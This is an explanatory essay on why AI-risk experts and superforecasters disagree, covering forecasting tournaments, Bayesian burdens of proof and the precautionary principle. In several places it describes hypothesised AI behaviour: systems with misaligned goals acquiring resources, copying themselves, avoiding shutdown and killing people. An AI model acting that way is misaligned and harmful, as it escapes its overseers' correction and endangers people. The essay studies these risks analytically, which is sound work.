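# Why experts and forecasters disagree about the burden of proof for dangerous technologies that do not yet exist

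## What the forecasting studies found

Specialists in the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and general forecasters with strong records give very different estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100. In a study from the spring of 2023, the median estimate was 25% in a group worried about AI and 0.1% in a more skeptical group. After the two groups debated for eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

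AI capable of such a thing did not exist when they made these forecasts, so neither side could estimate the risk by counting past accidents, as an insurer would. They had arguments, trends and comparisons with other events, and people disagree about how much such evidence a claim of danger needs before it deserves belief, and about who has to supply it. These questions about the burden of proof have also come up over other dangerous technologies that nobody had yet built. For AI, researchers have measured how far apart the two sides are and tested some explanations for the gap.

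The measurements used here come from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (the 2022 tournament) ran from June to October 2022. In April and May 2023, a much smaller follow-up (the 2023 collaboration) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why.

### Who was forecasting, and what

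Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name by forecasting accurately in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a couple of years. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author of both studies, popularized the term. Domain experts have specialist knowledge of the technology or risk in question and may have no forecasting record, although several of the worried experts in the 2023 collaboration had good public records on short-term questions.

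A forecaster's prior is the probability they give a claim before weighing a particular piece of evidence. Two people with different priors can remain far apart even when they agree on how much a new fact should count. Suppose one person puts the probability of disaster at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both learn something that triples the odds. The first moves to about 0.3% and the second to 50%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 50.

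Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. Much of the worry about catastrophe is that a very capable system with the wrong goals might treat people as a threat to its plans, or use up what they need to live.

"Existential catastrophe" has several meanings, and the forecasts depend on which one the question uses. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the 2023 collaboration by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted both human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to begin before 2100 and reduce either world output to below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the human population to below one million. Either condition had to last continuously for at least a million years.

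That is a very demanding standard. World output in 2022 was around $100 trillion and the population about eight billion, so a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave some 80 million alive and would not qualify unless the survivors' economy stayed tiny for a million years. The test for AI's role was looser. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers thought the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. So a war or an engineered plague could qualify if AI had been indispensable to it, even if no AI system had pursued a goal of its own.

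### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, with nearly equal numbers of superforecasters and domain experts. They answered questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, some to be resolved within a few years and others not until 2100. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks.

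Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, as well as written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone with a good argument had a motive to share it.

The median AI expert's final estimate was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For an AI catastrophe, which did not require everyone to die, the median was 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for the other sources of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

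Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's results, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite the incentives. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, people who revise each probability in proportion to the evidence. It would be less so if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, and did so more freely when a bad score could not embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

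The pattern in the forecasts is weaker support than it may seem, because someone who sincerely thinks dangerous AI is decades away would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for 2100. The misreading of other people's views is harder to explain away. But it concerns only one end of the debate, and superforecasters did not change their views either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

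### The 2023 collaboration

Some readers of the tournament report had simpler explanations for the standstill. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Other critics complained that discussion within teams had dwindled, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. If they were right, more time with better advocates should bring the two sides together.

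The institute designed the 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to find out. In this format, opponents first show that they can state each other's views fairly, then try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

For the skeptic group, the organisers chose 11 people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they wanted 11 people whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Many of these people were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.

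Before the debate, the organisers asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. The participants argued mostly on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. Each summarised the other's position, and then the pair looked for questions that might explain their disagreement. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including at least one from the AI company DeepMind. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

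Rosenberg and colleagues recorded these estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptic group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

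There is only weak evidence that the two groups' forecasts converged. The ratio between their medians fell from 250 to about 170, but the ratio between their means stayed at a little over 50 throughout. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell.

The participants' reasons for changing their forecasts make the project's effect look even smaller. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited events outside the project, mainly the attention that governments and the public were starting to give to AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. One of these three had dropped from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no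 reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

Part of the gap comes from the very strict definition of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The ratio is smaller than before, which suggests that a good part of the skeptics' tiny headline figure reflects how hard they think it is to kill everybody. But the two groups still differ by a factor of about thirty, and by more percentage points than before, so their disagreement is not just about the definition.

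The groups came closest on a much broader question about bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median skeptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%, though the concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100 and the skeptics spread theirs over the centuries. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, made this agreement on later danger its idea of the week. The word "skeptic" can obscure that agreement. Several members of the group said they were worried about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

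### How much weight the numbers can bear

In 2023, the organisers deliberately picked participants who disagreed, so the existence of a gap was not a finding. They took skeptics with estimates below 1%, looked for concerned participants with estimates above 10%, and left out everybody in between. The gap of a hundredfold or more is therefore between two groups selected to be far apart. The eightfold gap from 2022 better reflects the difference between a typical superforecaster and a typical AI expert, at least among people willing to join such a tournament.

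The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration does not represent AI experts in general, and the skeptics do not quite represent superforecasters. The median AI expert in 2022 gave a forecast of 3%, which was below the lowest starting forecast in the concerned group (4%) and equal to the highest among the skeptics. The median superforecaster in 2022 gave 0.38%, nearly four times the median skeptic's forecast. The questions differed slightly, since the 2022 question covered only extinction and the 2023 question also included collapse, which should raise forecasts if it changes them at all.

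The 11 concerned participants may also supply considerably fewer than 11 independent opinions because of how they were recruited. Staff at the foundation that funded the work recommended many of them, and others came from the related effective altruism community, where people often know the same arguments and trust the same authors. Under the study's rules, researchers from the foundation would also make up the panel that decides whether AI has caused a catastrophe. None of this shows that the concerned forecasts are wrong. With groups this small, one or two different recruits could also have shifted a median noticeably.

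A forecast made in 2023 about 2100 covers 77 years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. Tetlock and co-workers have found that experts beat a simple projection of past rates on some kinds of question over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years. One skeptic's initial estimate was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, and no one could use a scoring system to show whether that was better than one in a million. Many participants were modest about their own figures, and one of the concerned group called theirs a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

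Because of these limits, the collaboration's median forecasts are poor evidence of how great the danger is. The study is more useful as a test of whether long and serious argument brings determined opponents together, because such a test requires selecting people who disagree. It is still only one small test. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a peer-reviewed account by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The original report's subtitle referred to "the potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's refers only to "the limits". Most of the original team co-wrote the article, so it adds useful scrutiny from referees but is not an independent replication.

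### Did the two sides understand each other?

The participants argued for weeks and hardly changed their views, but the time they spent makes it less likely that they failed to listen to each other. If anything, the skeptics, whom critics of the 2022 tournament had suspected of ignorance, put in more work than the other side.

After the debate, Rosenberg and colleagues asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own case with its opponents' summary of it. The skeptics had argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, that theory should not count for too much without real examples, and that people would probably learn to control the technology. The concerned group listed much the same arguments when summarising the skeptics' case. Both groups also gave similar arguments for concern,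 naming fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, the shortage of useful precedents, commercial pressure on AI developers, and the possibility that a capable system might tend to acquire resources and avoid being shut down whatever its final goal.

The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case did not match it perfectly. The skeptics left out the claim that survival needs many things to go right, some of them unlikely. They included a point that the concerned group had stressed much less, that an extremely dangerous possibility calls for caution even when it is improbable. It seems that some skeptics thought their opponents wanted to act on a small chance because the stakes were high, when their opponents meant that the chance was not small.

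Participants' opinions of each other were mostly consistent with this. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics, and three were not. Some participants, possibly on both sides, still felt that the other group had misunderstood them, and the organisers never asked directly during the project whether people felt understood. Being able to list an opponent's arguments is also fairly weak evidence of understanding, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it compelling.

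Rosenberg and colleagues are inconsistent about how strongly their results count against poor engagement and misunderstanding as the cause of the gap. They call the evidence "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the study makes it hard to believe that the gap would close if the skeptics read the right essays, but it doesn't rule out a deeper misunderstanding that eight weeks was too short to correct.

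Differences over the near future did not explain much either. The answer to the best question due to be settled by 2030 would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. The groups had started from different priors, and forum posts and video calls gave them little new evidence about what AI would do. On that account, two reasonable people could finish roughly where they began without being especially stubborn.

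The two groups disagreed partly about how to apply a maxim they both accepted, that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity, which has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, will end within a lifetime, and they expected a great deal of proof from anyone who made it. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that people would go on living safely beside machines more intelligent than they are.

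Each side recognized a weakness in its own approach. The concerned participants knew that many people have predicted vast changes from technologies that turned out to matter little. The skeptics granted that no past case fits AI perfectly and that big changes sometimes come quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why some people default to one way of reasoning and some to the other, but they suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence cannot help the two groups choose between these approaches, because judging which claims are extraordinary requires a prior, and the groups disagree about the prior.

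## Two meanings of burden of proof

People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. In the same way, someone can think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and still want governments to spend money on preventing one. So an argument about who bears the burden of proof may be about what to believe or about what to do, and settling one question does not settle the other.

The evidential burden is how much evidence a claim needs before anyone should believe it, given how likely it seemed beforehand. The practical burden is who must show what before a company may build a technology or a government may restrict it, and what happens if nobody shows anything. A skeptic who tells a worried researcher "you haven't shown that AI will kill us" may be right, but it doesn't follow that AI companies should carry on as they please. Likewise, a good case for caution doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

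### Burdens in court and in debate

Lawyers divide the burden of proof further. In legal systems descended from English law, a party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence for the court to consider an issue at all. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury by the end. (English lawyers call the burden of production an "evidential burden", which is a narrower use of the term.)

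The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in 1981, in the case of a woman who said that a Texas state agency had discriminated against her because of her sex. Once she had produced enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the agency had to produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decisions, but it did not have to persuade the court that this was its real reason. It was always up to her to persuade the court that the agency had discriminated.

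Courts also set a standard of proof, which is how convinced the judge or jury must be. In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely than not to be true. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If it doesn't, the jury must acquit, even if it thinks the defendant is probably guilty.

The criminal standard is higher because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone, an English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury trying to minimize expected harm would convict only if the probability of guilt was above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. Judges do not ask juries to do this calculation, but it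 shows how the stakes can change the standard of proof while the evidence stays the same. For a technology that might kill everyone, the stakes lower the standard of proof for taking precautions, because failing to prevent the disaster would be much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

Philosophers who study argument have found similar burdens outside the courtroom. Nicholas Rescher, in *Dialectics* (1977), held that whoever makes a claim must support it throughout the debate, while the burden of replying shifts between the sides as each makes its points. He also described presumptions, which are claims that stand until someone gives a good enough reason to drop them. Douglas Walton added that people often adopt a presumption for practical reasons, so that they can act when evidence is missing. One of his examples is the rule that soldiers treat a weapon as loaded unless they have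 checked it. A soldier can follow this rule while believing that the gun is probably empty.

Rescher's rule about claimants does not settle much in the AI debate, because either side can describe the other as the claimant. "AI will wipe out humanity" is a claim, and so is "people will keep control of machines more capable than themselves". Walton's example is more helpful because it shows why a presumption of danger may be a good rule for handling AI even if it is a bad forecast.

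### How strong the evidence would have to be

Bayes' rule gives the size of the evidential burden, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

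The 2023 collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% for the skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. To reach the concerned group's median, the median skeptic would have to move from odds of about 0.0012 to odds of 0.25, which would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

A coin that is either fair or two-headed can illustrate that number. Each time it lands heads, the odds that it is two-headed double. Seven heads in a row give a likelihood ratio of 128 and eight give 256, so the skeptic needs evidence about as strong as a run of eight heads. A positive result on a medical test would be about that strong if the test detected 99% of cases and gave a false alarm for one healthy person in 210.

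It is possible to get this much evidence, but hard to get it from a single event. No event can be more than 100% likely if a catastrophe is coming, so an event with a likelihood ratio of 208 must have a chance of at most 1/208, or about 0.5%, if no catastrophe is coming. Skeptics would therefore hardly expect to see it. Weaker pieces of evidence can together reach the same total, because the ratios of independent pieces multiply. Two independent findings with ratios of about 14 each would be nearly enough.

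Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would revise their forecasts if particular events happened by 2030. The table shows the median skeptic's answers for three of the most alarming events, starting from a forecast of 0.1%. The last column shows the likelihood ratios implied by those answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Likelihood ratio |
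|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | about 10 |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.2% | 1.3% | about 13 |
| An AI autonomously influences the result of a democratic election | 0.4% | 1.5% | about 15 |

Even if AIs had killed large numbers of people twice by 2030, the median skeptic would still have put the risk at little more than 1%. One reason is that, taken together, the medians imply only about a 2.6% chance of seeing those two events by 2030 even if AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Many skeptics expected AI to become very dangerous only late in the century or after it. A catastrophe in 2090 need not be preceded by deadly events in the 2020s, so such events would not be especially strong evidence that one was coming.

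If the deadly events and the election both happened and were independent evidence, their combined ratio would be about 200, almost exactly what the skeptic needs. The actual ratio would be lower because they would not be independent. Each would show that AI was more powerful and worse controlled than skeptics had thought, so after one happened, the other would be less surprising and therefore weaker evidence.

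These ratios also come from group medians and may not describe any actual person. One skeptic thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities in the table's first row, but would have raised their forecast only from about 0.20% to 0.22% if they did. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which makes the finding almost useless as evidence. Another skeptic explained that an AI might only barely have such abilities, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence a person needs, but people can still disagree about how strong the evidence from a given discovery is.

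The concerned group would face the same burden in the other direction. To move from 20% to 0.12%, they would need evidence 208 times more probable if there is no catastrophe than if there is one. In 2023, a theoretical solution to alignment, accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it, would have moved the median concerned participant from 25% to 2%. That is a ratio of about 16 in favour of safety, which is large but far short of 208.

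### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a disaster. Without it, there is a probability p of a loss L. Paying for the precaution costs C whatever happens, and going without it costs pL on average. The precaution is worth paying for if pL is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C/L

The worse the disaster is compared with the cost of preventing it, the lower the probability at which prevention pays.

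If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of a precaution, the threshold for acting is 0.1%. Judging by their final medians, both groups in the 2023 collaboration would then act, though the skeptics, at 0.12%, only barely. If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold rises to 1% and only the concerned group would act. The groups would disagree about every precaution for which the loss is between 5 and about 830 times the cost. Both would act if the ratio were higher, and neither would if it were lower.

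Small changes would reverse the skeptics' decision at 1,000 to 1. Their median forecast was 0.10% at the start of the project, exactly on the threshold. Few precautions are certain to work, and if one removes only a fraction f of the risk, the rule becomes p > C/(fL). A precaution that works half the time therefore needs a probability above 0.2%, and the skeptics would reject it. The skeptics also disagreed among themselves. Their lowest final forecast was one in a million, and at that probability a precaution has to avert a loss a million times its cost.

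One skeptic thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were much too high. This is partly right. Sixty percent of humanity is about 4.8 billion people, so a 1% chance means 48 million expected deaths, and almost any affordable safety measure that would remove that risk is worth having. But a 25% chance means 1.2 billion expected deaths and justifies spending up to 25 times as much. Two people with these forecasts could agree to fund safety research and test new systems but disagree about whether to give up most of the benefits of AI for a generation.

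The threshold also assumes that people care only about the average outcome, and most don't. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, offers a choice between losing $20 for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, so it is slightly better by the rule above, but most people would rather lose the $20. Insurance companies profit from this preference. If governments share it, they will take precautions at somewhat lower probabilities than C/L. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two defences of giving extra weight to bad outcomes. One is that people may dislike not knowing the probabilities, and the other is that they may care more about the worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The paper favours the second defence, which would apply even if the skeptics and the concerned group agreed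 on a single probability.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can keep evidence and stakes entirely separate. According to the argument from inductive risk, a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is good enough, and how good it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Rudner, who gave a classic version in 1953, pointed out that people want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* notes that critics most often object to the idea that accepting a hypothesis means acting on it. Richard Jeffrey, one of the early critics, thought that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others.

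The 2023 forecasters gave probabilities, more or less as Jeffrey wanted, and the stakes did not require them to raise or lower their numbers. An official who has to certify a system as "safe" is in the position Rudner described, because calling the system safe both describes it and permits its use.

### Precaution or permission by default

Governments often have to decide before people agree on p, C or L, so they need a default. The two best-known are the precautionary principle and its opposite, which lets people go ahead unless someone shows good reason to stop them.

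The precautionary principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. By 2003, as Sunstein reports, versions of it had appeared in at least 14 international documents, with very different requirements. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992, states that when damage might be serious or irreversible, governments should not put off cost-effective measures just because the science is not fully certain. It does not specify who has to prove what.

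Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote the Wingspread Statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity that threatens to harm health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. How hard this burden is to meet depends on what they have to prove. Nobody could prove that a new chemical will never hurt anyone, but a company might well be able to show that it is less dangerous than the chemical it replaces.

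The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein uses, ranks versions of the precautionary principle by what they require of governments. Under the mildest version, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. Stronger versions require a margin of safety or the best available technology. Under the strictest, governments ban anything that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

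Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Much of the case for this default is that people learn how to make a technology safe by using it. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions, and a rule that banned transfusions until they were safe would have prevented those discoveries.

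Learning from accidents works only if the accidents are small enough to recover from. Thierer allows for this by accepting some precaution against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic, but it is not immediate if it is decades away. People will also disagree about whether it is tangible as long as the argument that AI could cause it is mostly theoretical. A government that applied all four tests strictly could therefore wait until it was too late to act.

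Each default rests on an assumption about the usual value of C/L. Permission by default makes sense if most new technologies do far more good than harm and their harms can be repaired. Precaution makes sense if the worst cases are so bad that avoiding them is worth giving up many useful inventions. A society can sensibly use permission for phone apps and precaution for reactors.

### Does precaution rule out every option?

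Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. On that reading, the principle forbids nuclear power, because a reactor might melt down. But a country without nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the principle also forbids banning nuclear power. The same conflict arises with long drug trials, which protect patients from dangerous drugs but delay access to good ones. A ban on genetically modified crops might avert some ecological harm but also deny poor countries cheaper and healthier food.

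Regulation can even increase the risk it is meant to reduce. When the US government considered tightening the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, estimates of the lives saved ranged from 5 to 112 a year, at a cost of over $200 million, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig private wells containing more arsenic than the water they had been buying.

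Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle useful, even though it would forbid everything if applied consistently, because they apply it to only some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing out on something new. They also tend to trust nature over technology and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. So they notice the risks of a nuclear reactor but overlook those of the coal that would replace it.

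This is a strong objection to the principle as Sunstein defines it. Steel calls the broader attack a dilemma, because critics also say that any weaker version, such as Rio's, is too obvious to be worth stating. That second claim is less convincing, since Sunstein himself cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. A principle that so many people reject is still worth stating, and Sunstein accepts that weak versions are useful for this reason. He suggests that, under weak versions, weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might oblige companies to disclose the risk, and stronger evidence still might justify controls.

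Some defenders have tried to save a stronger principle by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that its core is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Steel's summary, the rule applies only when nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe, taking it requires giving up very little, and every other option might end in catastrophe. Under those conditions the rule does not contradict itself, but Steel objects that almost any sensible rule would then give the same answer. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that an assortment of precautionary practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule.

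AI does not fit Gardiner's conditions well. Halting its development would be expensive, and no known precaution is sure to work. The forecasters in 2023 also gave probabilities, though these may not have been reliable. Gardiner's rule therefore avoids Sunstein's objection mostly because it does not apply to cases like AI.

In his own, more ambitious reply, Steel treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how much evidence of harm there must be, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. Whoever fills in the blanks must then check that the completed rule does not also prohibit the precaution itself, a requirement Steel calls consistency. If several precautions pass, the cheapest is best, and nobody comparing them may use scientific uncertainty to justify endless delay.

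The rule "if an activity might possibly cause serious harm, ban it" fails Steel's test when applied to nuclear power, because the ban might also cause serious harm by increasing the use of coal. A regulator could then demand better evidence of harm, or replace the ban with stricter safety standards, and apply the test again. Steel thinks some proposals will never pass. For example, if no version of the principle can consistently recommend the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, then nobody can use the principle to justify the invasion.

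This answers the charge that precaution forbids everything. It is also better than some earlier replies that Steel rejects. One of these is to ignore every risk that falls below a fixed standard of evidence, which doesn't help when the precaution's side effects also meet that standard. But consistency depends on which harms people find plausible. A rule might let governments pause any technology if there is credible evidence that it could cause extinction. Slower medical progress would not count against the pause, because it does not threaten extinction. A credible argument that the pause would hand the lead to a more reckless developer would count, and the pause might then fail the consistency test. A skeptic might also deny that the evidence of extinction was credible. Steel's rules would make the skeptic and the pause's supporters state their assumptions, but they could still reach opposite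 conclusions.

Sunstein's preferred alternative has a similar limitation. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he recommends weighing costs against benefits, which at least takes every risk into account. But with AI, the result depends heavily on p. If one adviser uses 0.12% and another uses 20%, the analysis will often lead them to opposite decisions.

### Small chances of enormous losses

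Because C/L gets smaller as the loss grows, people who want more caution about AI do not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. A typical argument is that the danger already deserves serious precautions if there is at least a 1% chance that companies will build AI far more capable than people within ten years, and if nobody can be confident humanity would survive it.

The 1% in this argument is the chance that the technology will be developed, not the chance of disaster. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the technology once developed, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%, which is exactly the threshold for a precaution that averts a loss 1,000 times its cost. That is enough to justify a good deal of research and testing, but not every proposed precaution.

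The obvious worry about this reasoning is that it can turn a negligible risk into an emergency without new evidence or a change in the forecast. One skeptic began the 2023 collaboration with a forecast of one in a billion. Since eight billion people are alive, that comes to eight expected deaths, which would justify very little. But extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and some philosophers think that this loss should count. If there would otherwise be a million future people for every person now alive, the same forecast means eight million expected lives lost.

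Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging to illustrate the extreme case of this problem. A stranger demands your money and threatens to use magical powers to kill an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but he can always name a bigger number. If your doubts don't grow as fast as his threats, he can eventually name a number so large that paying has the higher expected value. A policy that sets no minimum probability for the harms it considers could be exploited by anyone who describes a terrible enough harm.

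It would also face Sunstein's problem again. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster is enough to justify halting AI, then the tiny chance that AI would have saved humanity from an asteroid or a plague matters too. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to know which is larger.

One reply is to set a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for decisions about climate change, observes that scholars of the principle all seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against realistic possibilities. This rules out the mugger's threat, since nobody has any reason to believe in his magical powers. The minimum is harder to apply to a technology that does not exist yet. The concerned group thought that an AI catastrophe was obviously realistic, while some skeptics thought the stories about it had little to do with how the world works.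 Someone still has to show that the danger is realistic, which is a much lighter evidential burden than showing that catastrophe is probable.

A simpler reply is that most of the forecasts in the AI debate are not tiny. Sunstein, who dislikes extravagant precautions, thinks that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. The median skeptic's forecast of 0.12% is 120 times that probability, and the loss would be far greater. For someone with that forecast, the case for cheap precautions can rest entirely on the benefit to people who are already alive. The skeptic who puts the risk at one in a billion can reasonably refuse, and so can anyone who thinks that the proposed precaution would cost too much or would not work.

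## Choosing a starting probability from past cases

People can use Bayes' rule to work out how far new evidence should change their estimate, but they have to start from some prior. One way to choose a prior is to check how often similar things have happened before. An insurer who knows only that a driver is 40 years old can start with the share of 40-year-old drivers who crashed last year. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases with which someone compares a new one.

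The same driver also belongs to the class of people who live in Leeds, the class of people with red cars and countless others, each with its own accident rate. The English logician John Venn described this problem in the 1860s, and there is still no general rule for choosing the right class. Insurers manage without one because they have millions of claims and can check which classes predict accidents best.

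Nobody can run that check for AI that could destroy humanity, because no such AI has existed. Forecasters have to use things that resemble it in some way, and there are many candidates. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have likened AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and complains that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading policy astray. A political scientist's newsletter, *We're all going to die?*, says there are no valid cases. Both groups in the 2023 collaboration started from past cases, but they chose different ones.

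### Human survival, lost species and false alarms

Skeptics often started from the fact that our species is about 300,000 years old, and so has survived for about 3,000 centuries. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a probability from this kind of record. If something has failed to happen in n trials, and you knew nothing about its chances beforehand, the probability that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With n = 3,000, that is 1/3,002, or about 0.03% a century. Dividing zero extinctions by 3,000 would instead give a risk of zero, which can't be right for something that is possible.

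This figure covers extinction from every cause. The skeptics' final median for AI alone was 0.12%, about four times as high, so even they did not base their forecast only on the survival record.

One objection to relying on the record is that survivors never observe their own extinction. Even if the risk had been 50% a century, anyone left would look back and see no human extinction. On a strict version of this argument, the record is no evidence at all. But people can observe the extinction of other species. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a natural risk of about 0.01% a century. That is even lower than Laplace's figure, so natural extinction still seems very unlikely.

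A bigger weakness is that none of the 3,000 centuries contained AI more capable than people. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and if each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 47% chance of extinction by 2100. Hardly anyone believes that. The figure is so high because the rule assumes a 50% chance in the very first trial, and 81 years without extinction are too few to outweigh that assumption, although 3,000 centuries are enough. A technology that does not exist yet has no trials, so the forecast is just the forecaster's starting assumption.

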